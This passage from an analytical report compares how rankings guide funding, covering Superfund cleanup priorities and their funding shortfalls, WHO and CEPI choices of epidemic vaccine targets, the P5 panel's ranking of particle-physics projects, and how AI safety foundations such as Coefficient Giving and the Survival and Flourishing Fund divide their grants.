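Taxes on oil, chemicals and company profits supplied most of the fund until they expired at the end of 1995. The programme then came to depend on annual appropriations from Congress, which fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, adjusted for inflation, according to GAO. The number of sites where all construction finished each year fell by 84%. The campaign group CHEJ reported that GAO also found a lack of money had delayed about a third of the new projects that were ready to begin in those years.

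Later accounts describe the same problem. Probst (2018) told a House committee that the agency had delayed some cleanups in 14 of the previous 17 years. Over the last five of those years, the year-end shortfall for waiting projects averaged $67 million. Probst suspected that the true shortfall was much larger, because the figure left out sites the agency had never listed and studies it had stretched over more years.

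At the end of 2019, the EPA reported 34 unfunded Superfund projects, the largest backlog in at least 15 years, according to an Associated Press story carried by TribLive. Yet the White House soon proposed cutting Superfund by $113 million, as Waste Today's *Trump calls for Superfund cleanup funding cuts* reported. A spokeswoman replied that the agency would keep prioritizing the sites with the greatest risk. In PBS's *Backlog of toxic Superfund clean-ups grows under Trump*, Judith Enck, a former regional head of the EPA, argued that the agency should have been asking Congress for more money. Ranking can put the worst sites first, but only a larger budget or cheaper cleanups will reduce the backlog.

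By December 2021, projects at 49 sites were waiting, some for more than five years. Congress had just passed an infrastructure law with $3.5 billion for Superfund, and the agency announced it would use part of the first $1 billion to clear the backlog, according to ENR's *EPA Allocates $1B in New Federal Funds for Superfund Projects*. The years of preparation helped because the agency already had a list of designed projects to spend the money on.

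The same law and another in 2022 also brought back taxes on chemicals and oil, but these have raised less than expected. In March 2024, officials expected $2.17 billion for that fiscal year, according to Gómez (2025) in *Many Factors Can Affect Cleanup of Sites Across the U.S.*, but the Treasury collected $1.46 billion. By October 2024, the agency had spent or committed almost $3.3 billion of the infrastructure money, and Inside Climate News questioned in *New Jersey Leads the Nation in Superfund Sites* how it could start new cleanups in 2026.

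In fiscal 2026, the long-term cleanup programme received no annual appropriation and relied entirely on the taxes. The Treasury had collected about $1.61 billion for that year, a modest improvement, but the money also has to cover other Superfund work. The EPA says it aims to prevent a new backlog. The agency can spend the taxes without waiting for Congress to appropriate them each year, but its budget now depends on how much tax the oil and chemical industries pay, which has little to do with how many dangerous sites need work.

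### Criticisms of the score

Officials base the score on data that they already have or can usually collect in a single visit, so they rate some sites too high and others too low. By 1988, the EPA had removed three sites from the list after detailed studies found no significant threat, while a review found that some sites below the cutoff could also be dangerous. The EPA replied that the score was only a screening tool. About 30,000 sites were awaiting or undergoing assessment, too many to study in depth. Lowering the cutoff to include more dangerous sites would also let in more harmless ones.

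When the agency proposed collecting more data, many commenters objected that scoring would become too slow and expensive and leave less money for cleanup. Both complaints are reasonable, since the money needed for better information about 30,000 sites could have cleaned up some of them.

The agency tested the draft of its new system and three alternatives against the judgment of its senior staff on 20 sites, and the draft came closest to the staff's ranking. This is modest support for the draft, because the sites were not a random sample and the staff could agree only on broad groups, not the order of individual sites. The agency acknowledged that a second panel might have reached different conclusions. It also sorted the listed sites into groups to discourage people from reading much into small differences in score.

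EPA's *Addition of a Subsurface Intrusion Component to the Hazard Ranking System* (2017) first gave sites points for hazardous substances that seep into buildings from the ground below. Before then, more data on this danger would not have helped, because the system left it out.

Scores may also cluster just above the cutoff. Officials can list a site based on one pathway, so once its score reaches 28.5 they have little reason to pay for tests on the other three. Two sites with similar scores could then differ greatly in their true risk. The small number of test sites between 25 and 30 is some evidence against clustering, but nobody's funding depended on those scores. The scores of sites proposed for the list would be better evidence.

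Companies have the opposite incentive, to keep their sites' scores below the 28.5 cutoff. In a court case published by FindLaw, the company USM argued that the agency had made four scoring errors and that correcting them would bring its site below the cutoff, although the official score was far above it.

A company could also remove just enough waste to avoid being listed. The EPA originally guarded against this by scoring sites as they were before any cleanup. In 1990 it began giving credit for early cleanup, to encourage companies to act quickly. The credit covers only waste properly removed before the site inspection. Supplying clean water to one of the smelter's 22 neighbours would not take the site below the cutoff, because the groundwater would still be contaminated.

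The agency has never claimed that the score accounts for cost. When it adopted the system in 1982, it stated that the score did not address whether a cleanup was feasible or desirable. Leaving out cost makes sense at the screening stage, when nobody has chosen a remedy. Even later estimates can be poor. Officials told GAO in 2010 that cleanups often cost more than expected because the contamination turned out to be worse. But leaving out cost is harder to justify for the priority panel, which ranks projects after engineers have estimated their costs.

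### Homeland security grants and guaranteed minimums

The Department of Homeland Security uses risk differently when it divides grants for terrorism preparedness among states. Its formula is based on threat, vulnerability and consequences, so a small change in a state's estimated risk need not decide whether it gets any money. But Congress also guarantees every state a minimum. Since 2012, the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007 has set this at 0.35% of the combined funding for two programmes, one for states and the other for high-risk cities.

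Suppose Congress provides $400 million for the states and $600 million for the cities. Each state must receive at least $3.5 million, so the minimums for the 50 states take up $175 million, or 44% of the states' programme, regardless of the formula. A state whose share of the risk doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% would get nothing extra, because the formula would give it only $800,000, which is still below the minimum.

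The guarantee has a practical justification, because every state needs some basic ability to respond and estimates of terrorist risk are very uncertain. It also gives senators from low-risk states a reason to vote for the programme. Superfund's concession to states is much cheaper. Each state can nominate one site regardless of its score, but nomination only makes the site eligible for construction money, and the project must still compete for it.

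## Rankings made for a waiting funder: epidemic vaccines and particle physics

Superfund's rankings help the EPA choose among sites it already has a duty to deal with. In epidemic vaccines and particle physics, funders wanted a ranking because they had money to spend and far more requests than they could pay for. A new vaccine fund took most of its first targets from a World Health Organization (WHO) list, and the US government paid for the main projects that physicists recommended in 2014. Physicists ranked projects again in 2023, but the government cancelled their first choice in 2025 and has put off most of the others.

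### How WHO chose its priority diseases

In May 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, WHO's member states asked it to speed up research on diseases that could cause similar emergencies. Experts drew up a first list that December. According to Infection Control Today's *WHO Issues List of Top Emerging Diseases Likely to Cause Major Epidemics*, they left out HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, avian flu and dengue because these already had large control and research efforts. The list therefore covered neglected dangers rather than the diseases that killed the most people.

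WHO then spent a year developing a more careful method, which Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues (2018) describe in *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases*. One group of experts had defined the criteria, such as how easily a disease spreads between people and how badly it could disrupt society. A second group reviewed and weighted them. In January 2017, a committee of 24 experts used the weighted criteria to judge the diseases. Separating these jobs made it harder for anyone to adjust the weights in favour of a particular disease.

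The committee began with 18 diseases. It kept the eight from the 2015 list and used a short Delphi process to score the other ten from 0 to 1,000. A score of 0 meant that the disease had no epidemic potential, or that effective vaccines or treatments were already on sale. Five of the ten were added to the shortlist, bringing it to 13 diseases.

For each criterion, every expert then scored the 13 diseases on a sliding scale from 0 to 10. Only the distances between diseases counted, so scores of 3 and 5 meant the same as 7 and 9. Software turned the scores into pairwise comparisons and combined the experts' answers with a geometric mean, which makes opposite judgments cancel out. If one expert considers disease A four times as transmissible as B and another thinks the reverse, the geometric mean of their ratios, 4 and ¼, is 1, a tie. An ordinary average would be about 2.1, making A look about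 twice as transmissible.

After weighting the criteria, the committee had three groups:

- **Top:** Ebola, Marburg, MERS, SARS, Zika and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever
- **Middle:** Lassa fever, Nipah and Rift Valley fever
- **Bottom:** severe fever with thrombocytopenia syndrome (SFTS), South American haemorrhagic fever, plague and hantavirus

The top six went straight onto the final list. The scores of the other seven overlapped too much to separate them, so the committee discussed them in another Delphi round. It then added the whole middle group and SFTS, but not plague or hantavirus, which had scored in the same group as SFTS.

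Si Mehand and colleagues tested how much the ranking depended on the weights. When they gave every criterion the same weight, only Lassa and Rift Valley fever changed places. Dropping the criterion on existing vaccines and treatments, or doubling its weight, made no notable difference. The scores therefore ranked the diseases mainly by threat, and neglect counted mostly earlier, when the experts decided which diseases to consider.

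Stable results can still all have the same bias. The diseases with the most support had all recently caused major outbreaks, and Si Mehand and colleagues thought the method needed more protection against experts' tendency to favour what they remember best.

### How a vaccine fund used the list

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for vaccines that companies have little commercial reason to develop. Its founders were the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum. It began in January 2017 with $460 million, according to CIDRAP's *New $460 million effort takes aim at MERS, Lassa, Nipah*. By that October, funders had committed about $620 million.

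CEPI's *Preliminary Business Plan 2017-2021* (2016) estimated that developing vaccines against ten diseases on WHO's list through mid-stage human trials could cost up to $3.7 billion, including pilot factories and stockpiles. CEPI hoped to raise between $600 million and $1 billion, which it thought would cover two or three diseases, so it could not simply adopt WHO's list.

A CEPI task team scored possible vaccines for 12 diseases, three of which were not on WHO's list. A disease qualified only if it could cause an epidemic and a vaccine for it had a weak commercial market. The main criterion was feasibility, which the team judged by whether a vaccine had protected animals, whether scientists knew which immune response would protect people, and whether manufacturers had a workable way to make it. How much harm a disease might do and how easily it could spread were secondary criteria. CEPI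 thus considered tractability, neglectedness and scale, but put tractability ahead of scale.

In November 2016, each of the 20 members of CEPI's scientific committee cast three votes. Hatchett (2017), CEPI's chief executive, gives the results in *Accelerating Vaccine Development for Epidemic Preparedness*. The table compares the votes with WHO's scores from two months later.

| Disease | CEPI votes | WHO group, January 2017 | CEPI's response |
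|---|---|---|---|
| MERS | 20 | Top | First call for proposals |
| Lassa fever | 15 | Middle | First call for proposals |
| Nipah | 11 | Middle | First call for proposals |
| Chikungunya | 9 | Not on the shortlist | Added later |
| Rift Valley fever | 5 | Middle | Added later |

CEPI followed its committee's order closely. The top three became its first targets, and CEPI (2021) lists the other two among the priorities of its first strategy. The margin at the cutoff was small, however. If one member had switched from Nipah to chikungunya, the two would have tied.

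CEPI followed WHO's list much more loosely. Four of its five choices were on the list, as was Ebola, for which CEPI planned to finish vaccine work that others had begun. But Zika, SARS, Marburg and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, all in WHO's top group, received no votes, while chikungunya received CEPI money although WHO (2018) reconsidered it and left it off. The list supplied candidates, but CEPI's choices depended heavily on feasibility and its other criteria.

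Readiness for human trials can't have decided the vote either. In mid-2016, some vaccines against chikungunya and Rift Valley fever had reached mid-stage trials or beyond, while no vaccine against Lassa or Nipah had been through any human trial. CEPI's plan gave vaccines a 57% chance of passing the last laboratory stage, 72% for the first human trials and 79% for the next. A vaccine starting in the laboratory would have a 32% chance of passing all three stages (0.57 × 0.72 × 0.79), compared with 79% for one that had already reached the third.

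The plan was to support seven to nine vaccines so that four to six would succeed, but nine vaccines starting in the laboratory would produce only about three successes on average. The committee made that target harder to reach by choosing Lassa and Nipah. It may have chosen them because of their severity. Nipah kills up to 80% of patients, compared with about 0.1% for chikungunya.

After the vote, CEPI issued a public request for proposals on named subjects. Outside experts reviewed the applications in July 2017, the scientific committee met in August, and the board considered the recommendations in September. CEPI awarded its first grants in spring 2018, worth up to $174 million for Nipah, Lassa and MERS together, according to Dumiak (2019) in *A fast track for vaccine development*. Dumiak reports only the total, so the article doesn't show whether MERS, the only unanimous choice, also received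 the most money.

A second call funded general methods for making vaccines quickly. CEPI wanted a system that could go from identifying a target on a new virus to a vaccine ready for trials within 16 weeks. CEPI could not have judged this project properly from a ranking of known diseases, because the project is mainly useful against diseases that nobody has listed.

### The 2024 revision

For its next revision, WHO asked more than 200 scientists to review 1,652 pathogens in 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria. WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) recommends research on whole families instead of a short list of diseases. In families with epidemic potential, scientists would study a representative member, or "prototype", in the hope that what they learned would apply to its relatives.

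WHO compares the older approach to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, because researchers study the pathogens with the most data, and those pathogens then look like the greatest threats. CEPI's emphasis on feasibility could make this worse, because a poorly studied virus has no animal tests or promising vaccine in its favour. But money spent on poorly studied viruses may produce no vaccine at all.

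The new list rates more than 30 named pathogens as high risks, including dengue, plague, several types of influenza, and chikungunya, for which CEPI had been funding vaccines for years. It describes the danger better than the old list but is less useful for deciding what to fund. At $370 million each, the upper end of CEPI's 2016 estimate, vaccines for 30 pathogens would cost about $11 billion. The cost might be much lower, since some of these diseases already have vaccines and work on a prototype pathogen might help against its relatives.

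CEPI nevertheless supported the change, having already funded rapid methods for unknown diseases. In Scientific American's *These Pathogens Could Spark the Next Pandemic, Scientists Warn* (2024), the virologist Naomi Forrester-Soto called the list reasonable but warned that scientists have "almost never predicted the next pathogen to emerge". If that is right, funders should care more about how widely a vaccine's technology can be adapted than about the exact order of the diseases.

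### How physicists fit a ranking to a budget

The US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) pay for most American particle physics. About once a decade, they ask their joint advisory committee to form a temporary subpanel, the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5), to recommend what to build. URA, an association of research universities, dates the panel's role to 2003.

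Physicists first hold their own long planning exercise, called Snowmass, in which anyone can propose an experiment. According to P5's latest report, *Exploring the Quantum Universe* (2024), the panel of about 30 physicists then held six town halls in 2023, which drew nearly 2,800 registrations, including repeat sign-ups. The panel then met in private to choose among the proposals.

The agencies had given the panel two budgets for the ten years to 2033. The lower one would rise by 2% a year, while the higher one would follow the amounts in a 2022 law until 2027 and then rise by 3% a year. At the 3% inflation the panel assumed, the lower budget would lose about 8% of its buying power between 2024 and 2033.

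The proposals from Snowmass would have cost many times what these limits allowed, so the panel had to reject some of them. It judged large and medium projects first on scientific merit, then on how complete their designs were and how risky they were. A separate group of project managers examined the costs of the large projects and gave low, middle and high estimates. The panel also counted the cost of running each experiment and paying scientists to use it, so that it would not favor projects that were cheap to build but expensive to run.

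The report lists the projects the panel turned down as well as those it recommended. Building a particle collider in the United States to study the Higgs boson would have required a budget several times larger, so the panel recommended contributing to one abroad. It could afford only one of two proposed dark matter experiments. It rejected an accelerator upgrade at Fermilab, the national particle physics laboratory near Chicago, in favour of a cheaper one that would deliver most of the power sooner.

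Using two budgets also shows what extra money would buy. The United States could host the dark matter experiment under the higher budget, but would pay less than half the cost of an experiment in another country under the lower one. This comparison is much closer to a marginal value than a rank is, although the panel did not try to express scientific discoveries in dollars.

The order of projects can even change with the budget, which a single list would not show. One of the panel's choices was a second phase of DUNE, an experiment that will send neutrinos from Fermilab to detectors deep underground. With enough money, the panel would upgrade the beam and then add a third detector, though with less it would put the detector first. Either would eventually yield the same amount of data from the beam, but the detector can also observe exploding stars and is more likely to attract foreign partners.

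### What the agencies paid for

When the agencies commissioned a successor to the 2014 panel's report, they wrote that Congress and physicists had received the report well, and that a 2019 review had found many of its recommendations being carried out. The government has since paid for the Rubin Observatory in Chile, which is now operating, as well as the first phase of DUNE and an upgrade to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva. Several medium-sized projects from the report are also producing results.

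The 2023 panel made finishing such projects its highest priority under either budget. It then ranked five major new ones. Rameika (2026), of the Department of Energy, reported on their progress in May 2026 in *HEP to DPF*:

| Rank | New project | Department of Energy's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CMB-S4, telescopes to study the early universe | Ended |
| 2 | Second phase of DUNE | No start until the first phase is nearly complete, after 2030–31 |
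| 3 | Contribution to a Higgs collider abroad | Still considering how much it can support |
| 4 | Large dark matter experiment | Paused |
| 5 | IceCube-Gen2, a neutrino detector at the South Pole | Not involved |

CMB-S4 would have cost about $900 million, split roughly evenly between the two agencies. It needed telescopes in Chile and at the South Pole, where NSF runs the American station. But the station was short of power and beds, and its buildings were sinking into the snow. Scientific American's *The U.S. Just Axed Its Boldest Cosmology Experiment in Generations* reports that NSF ruled out the site in May 2024. The team proposed a version in Chile alone for about half the price, but the agencies still withdrew their support in July 2025.

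The panel might have foreseen some of this, since official reviews had warned about the station for more than a decade. Yet the physicists' advisory committee had also rated CMB-S4 "ready to initiate construction", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Experts who rank projects in their own science can easily overlook a problem that is the responsibility of whoever maintains the buildings. The agencies now plan modest upgrades to existing telescopes, which Rameika expects to recover a significant part of the lost science.

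The budget also fell short of the panel's lower scenario, which assumed growth of 2% a year. The Department of Energy's particle physics budget instead fell by 2% in 2026, to about $1.19 billion. The department treated the $412 million for construction as fixed and spent 5% more on running facilities, so research funding fell by 8%. The panel had wanted more money for research and had turned down some projects partly to make room for it.

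DUNE adds to the budget pressure. By 2026 it was more than $100 million behind its funding plan, and part of its construction at Fermilab had come in at twice the expected cost. Rameika wrote that existing projects and the move to operating them would use up the whole budget for the next five years. For 2027, the president asked for $1.12 billion and a House committee proposed $1.26 billion. The Senate's version was still a draft late in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

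The agencies did follow the panel's first priority, which was to finish the projects they had started. This is weak evidence that the ranking influenced them, because they had already told the panel in their letter that they took those commitments very seriously. They would probably have finished the projects anyway. The 2014 report is better evidence of influence, since its recommendations came before most of the construction money.

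### What made these rankings usable

CEPI and the physics agencies both had money, or a good prospect of it, before the ranking began. Their experts ranked things that the funder could buy, such as a vaccine programme or a telescope, and knew roughly how much they could spend. The people who would do the work had agreed to support the result. Large vaccine companies had joined CEPI from the start, and wanted a clear set of priorities before they took on more risk. The physicists' advisory committee strongly endorsed the 2023 plan, although many of its members' colleagues had lost their projects.

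The EPA's 1987 ranking had none of these features. Its experts ranked problems without considering costs, for an agency whose budget Congress controlled. WHO's list also ranks hazards and comes with no budget. It influenced spending once CEPI had narrowed it to a few vaccines CEPI could pay for. Among the AI surveys, O'Brien and colleagues' came closest to having these features, because it asked what researchers could achieve with $10 million, but the sum was hypothetical.

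The Ebola epidemic, which killed thousands of people and embarrassed governments, is an obvious rival explanation for CEPI. Without it, WHO's list and CEPI probably wouldn't have existed in the same form, so the size of the budget can't be credited to the ranking. But Ebola doesn't explain why CEPI chose Lassa and Nipah over Zika, and the rankings did influence that choice. Outbreaks also don't always lead to lasting investment. CEPI's founders complained that governments had failed to act after SARS in 2003 and the flu pandemic of 2009.

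Ebola was also on an earlier list that came with funding. The US government had classed the virus as a top-priority pathogen, partly because it feared bioterrorism, and had paid for most of the research over the previous 15 years. Several vaccines were therefore ready for human trials when the epidemic began in 2014, although there was almost no market for them. That fear probably explains both the classification and the funding, so officials may have used the list for little more than deciding where to send the money.

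For physics, the main rival explanation is that the field is small and cohesive. Cohesion surely makes a ranking easier to defend, but on this evidence it matters less than whether the funder can still pay. Particle physicists depend on the same two agencies and often share machines, so a group that loses one decade has good reason to accept the result and try again. Physicists were just as united behind CMB-S4, which astronomers had also ranked highly, but it still lost its funding and its site. In vaccines, CEPI turned a ranking into grants even though its members included governments, charities and competing companies.

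## How foundations divide money for AI safety

Like CEPI, the foundations that pay for AI safety have money to spend before anyone ranks the projects. Since 2025 they have been able to consult published rankings of AI hazards and research, but they have their own ways of deciding. At Coefficient Giving, staff choose areas of work and then look for people to do it. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a dozen outside advisers estimate how much good each grant would do, and an algorithm divides the money.

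### Who gives how much

The table uses figures that Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026. They are meant to cover only AI safety, and many are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Staff forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a web page since removed |
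| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit, including other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Main round, already announced |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | First round, results unpublished |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Private communication |
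| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Mostly estimates |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough, partly because some money is counted twice when one fund gives to another. Even if a third of the money expected in 2026 is never given, giving will have more than doubled in a year.

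Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, lists 232 grants for 2025 in its public database, but the database omits a $160 million grant, announced in July 2026, to an organisation called Resolution. It is unclear whether the $1 billion forecast covers only AI. Coefficient's staff have described it as money for AI, while Manifund's profile describes it as money for catastrophic risks, which could include pandemics. Coefficient expects its biosecurity team alone to direct more than $100 million in 2026.

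Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, so most of the money it reports directing is theirs. It reported directing over $50 million in 2025, and later statements gave figures of over $60 million and over $75 million. The highest figure covers all of Longview's causes, including nuclear weapons.

### How Coefficient Giving chooses

Coefficient's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which invites trainees to join the team for a few months. To assess a possible project, trainees interview outside experts and write up its importance, neglectedness and tractability, the factors that 80,000 Hours multiplies together. To prepare a request for proposals, the team reviews the research literature, consults many outsiders, and then describes the kinds of work it wants to fund.

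The biosecurity team issued such a call in spring 2026. The team asked for ways to prevent engineered biological threats and to respond better if prevention fails. It described dangers including mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and AI tools that help attackers make weapons. Anyone could apply, starting with a form of no more than 500 words.

A request for proposals fails if nobody suitable applies, so Coefficient increasingly looks for founders itself. Staff identify something the field lacks, sketch an organisation that could provide it, find someone to run it and help that person start. The needs they have named include a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised auditors, and technology for checking whether countries are complying with an agreement on AI. Coefficient closed one of its requests for proposals to free staff for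 this work.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders to take on problems that it says "no one owns". Funding starts at $200,000 for a new organisation and can exceed $200 million for one that is ready to grow. Founders have to apply, but Coefficient has listed organisations it would like to see, so applicants don't have to work out what the field needs by themselves.

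This method depends heavily on the staff being right about what is missing. If a request for proposals names an unpromising area, the funder may learn this from the lack of good applications. A founder recruited with the promise of several million dollars is less likely to warn the funder.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has set up a fund spanning several causes, criticises funders who fix each cause's share before choosing projects. A good project can lose out because others in the same cause are weak, and the shares can go out of date as returns change. If a foundation's teams each compare only their own projects, they could easily miss such a change.

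### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its S-process, short for "simulation process", advisers called recommenders state marginal values directly. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with 12 recommenders.

For each applicant, a recommender enters the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and the shape of the curve between them. The funder draws similar curves for the value of letting each recommender direct more money. The software simulates handing out the budget in steps of $1,000. Each $1,000 goes to the recommender whom the funder values most at that point, and that recommender passes it to the applicant they value most. The software updates the curves before the next step.

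Suppose two recommenders, Rosa and Tom, are considering a testing lab and a policy group, and all their curves are straight lines.

| | Value of first dollar | Worth nothing after |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa on the lab | 10 | $500,000 |
| Rosa on the policy group | 2 | $200,000 |
| Tom on the lab | 6 | $300,000 |
| Tom on the policy group | 5 | $500,000 |

The funder has $400,000 and trusts Tom and Rosa equally, so they take turns allocating it. Both begin by giving to the lab. Once the lab has $50,000, Tom values its next dollar at 5, the same as the policy group's first dollar, and he switches to the policy group. Rosa stays with the lab. The lab ends up with $225,000, including $200,000 from Rosa, and the policy group gets $175,000 from Tom. If the funder gave Rosa three turns for each of Tom's, the lab would get about $310,000 and the policy group about $90,000.

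A single recommender who used the average of their curves would give the lab $283,000 and the policy group $117,000. This split is efficient because the next dollar would be worth the same whichever applicant received it. Taking turns gives a different split because it lets Tom support a group that Rosa values little. After their turns, the average value of another dollar is 3.5 for the lab and 1.75 for the policy group.

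The fund combines the two approaches. Alongside the human recommenders, it includes a simulated one that uses the average of their curves, rescaled to give each person equal influence. The simulated recommender accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025. This included $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that many recommenders presumably liked moderately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, got $1.56 million from the three recommenders on the "freedom" track and only $46,000 from the six on the main track.

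Letting one enthusiastic recommender fund a project is wise if that person knows something the others don't. But in the TASTE experiment, safety researchers who had not talked to each other agreed on which proposal was better barely more often than chance. Much of a recommender's enthusiasm may therefore be noise, which averaging across recommenders would reduce.

The software doesn't allow marginal value to rise along a curve, so a recommender can't show that a programme needs, say, $2 million before it achieves anything. Straight-line curves also reward applicants for asking for more. Suppose a group's first dollar is worth 10 and the money runs out when the next dollar anywhere is worth 4. The group gets $120,000 if it convinces a recommender that it could use up to $200,000, and $240,000 if it claims it could use $400,000 and is believed. Recommenders can bend the curve to correct for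 this, but only if they notice that the request is inflated.

A recommender who thinks a project would do harm can argue against it but can't cancel out someone else's support. The head of the organisation that runs the process admitted that this caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators in 2026, and that some recommended applications went unfunded. The fund has since asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants.

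Lightcone Commons, which began in 2026, uses a similar process for several funders at once. Each funder might hope that another will pay for a project they both like. According to *Lightcone Commons*, funders who want the same grant therefore share its cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. If one funder is giving away $10 million and another $5 million, they pay $200,000 and $100,000 of a $300,000 grant.

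### Whether funders use the published rankings

Neither Coefficient's 2026 biosecurity call nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund's descriptions of its 2026 tracks and themes cite any published ranking of AI hazards or of research. The fund does quote a statement, signed by AI researchers and company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That statement gives a reason to fund AI safety but doesn't help funders choose between projects.

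These two cases are weak evidence that funders ignore rankings. Both calls came out before the Delphi panel's results in June 2026 and *AI Security Priorities* in July, so their writers could have cited only O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 survey of research areas. They consult the literature and outside experts when they write a call, so they could also have read that survey without mentioning it. Calls written after the summer of 2026 will be a better test.

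Grant announcements are even less informative. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list gives "general support" as the purpose of almost every grant, so a reader can't tell which hazard the money is meant to address. Longview Philanthropy says it sends reports on its private funds only to donors, which lets those funds support confidential projects.

The names of the fund's tracks can also mislead, because recommenders on any track can support any application. The freedom track is about preventing concentrations of authority, which resembles the Delphi panel's "power centralisation". Its recommenders directed $31.2 million in 2026, compared with an advance estimate of $2 million to $4 million, but this does not show that the fund now considers this hazard the most urgent. In 2025, when the freedom recommenders directed $14 million, applications marked only for freedom received $1.1 million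 from all the tracks together, and those marked for both freedom and fairness received $10.7 million.

Funders' priorities partly overlap with the panel's. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor launched in September 2026, lists loss of control, cybersecurity, power concentration and weapons of mass destruction. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience covers biological and cyber threats, model safety, and AI's effects on young people. False information, which was in the panel's top five, does not appear in Manifund's summaries of either funder's priorities. The overlap is poor evidence that the panel influenced these funders, because cyberattacks and biological weapons were prominent concerns long before it met.

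Most of Tallinn's priorities are measures, such as certifying data centres, limiting the speed of AI development, and building off-switches, rather than hazards. A ranking of hazards would help little in choosing between an off-switch and a speed limit, since both might reduce several of the same risks.

### The shortage of grantmakers

In spring 2026, Coefficient's staff argued that AI safety was short of people to find and assess projects, not of money. They expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, they wrote, the money would usually go unspent for another year. They already had dozens of ideas for new organisations.

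If the money would only be delayed without a new grantmaker, the grantmaker's contribution is the value that would be lost to the delay, rather than the whole $30 million. Suppose a grant made a year late does 10% less good. Making $30 million in grants one year earlier then adds the equivalent of $3 million in grants, still far more than a salary. If AI is advancing so fast that a year's delay halves the value of a grant, the figure is $15 million.

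The blogger Scott Alexander, listed as an adviser in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), was unconvinced. He named five organisations, including the model evaluators METR and Apollo Research, that could each use another $10 million. The fund hires people temporarily, many with less experience than Coefficient seemed to want, and within a month or two they direct millions of dollars. Alexander argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it does more harm than good.

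Coefficient's reply gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap:

- It may want money from other donors, to depend less on Coefficient.
- Its extra work may be useful but fall below Coefficient's minimum return.
- It may have become able to use more money only after its last grant.
- It may be waiting for staff to review it.

The first is a shortage of other donors, and the second is a shortage of good enough uses for money, so only the last two support the claim that grantmakers are the bottleneck.

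The reply also said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications, whereas Coefficient wanted most of its new staff time for planning strategy and recruiting founders, which take much longer. This difference answers Alexander's dilemma, because temporary advisers can be good at judging applications without being able to create organisations. But it also means the shortage results partly from Coefficient's choice of the slower method. That choice is right if the new organisations do enough extra good to justify the time, but the reply gave no figures to show that they do.

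The reply also suggests that funders may not already know their priorities. Some of the new staff would work out strategies for subjects such as information security and the character of AI systems. Coefficient had a list of gaps, but it still needed people to decide which ways of filling them were worth funding. A study of which mitigations work, like the one Saeri and colleagues propose, could save those people some time, and much more than a ranking of hazards would.

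A shortage of money sometimes limits smaller grants. In summer 2026, a new programme, grantmaking.ai, had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the money covered only 33. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that its recommenders would have made with a larger budget, for other donors to consider. This list is close to a published estimate of what additional money would fund.

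The shortage of experienced staff may also have eased at Coefficient. It extended its spring application deadline because too few people had applied, but by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles. It had also handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that decides its smallest grants in five days on average. Passing small, routine grants to other organisations is a sensible response to the shortage because it leaves experienced staff more time for large grants.

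### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient provided about 72% of the money in Manifund's table for 2025 and is expected to provide about 54% in 2026. If it gave a quarter less than planned in 2026, the shortfall would exceed the total expected from the eight smallest funders in the full list.

The lower share makes the field look less dependent on one fortune than it is. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supports Coefficient, is also giving $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and Tallinn is giving the other $34 million. Both men are also funding Lightcone Commons. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025. Tallinn was the only donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round that year. A list of the same three funders for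 2026 could include Moskovitz's money twice, through Coefficient and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

A dominant funder can compare many projects and has less reason to wait for someone else to pay. But its mistakes about what matters affect the whole field, and a group it rejects has few other places to go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to attract more donors by offering to match their gifts. Almost $10 million of its 2025 recommendations were matching offers.

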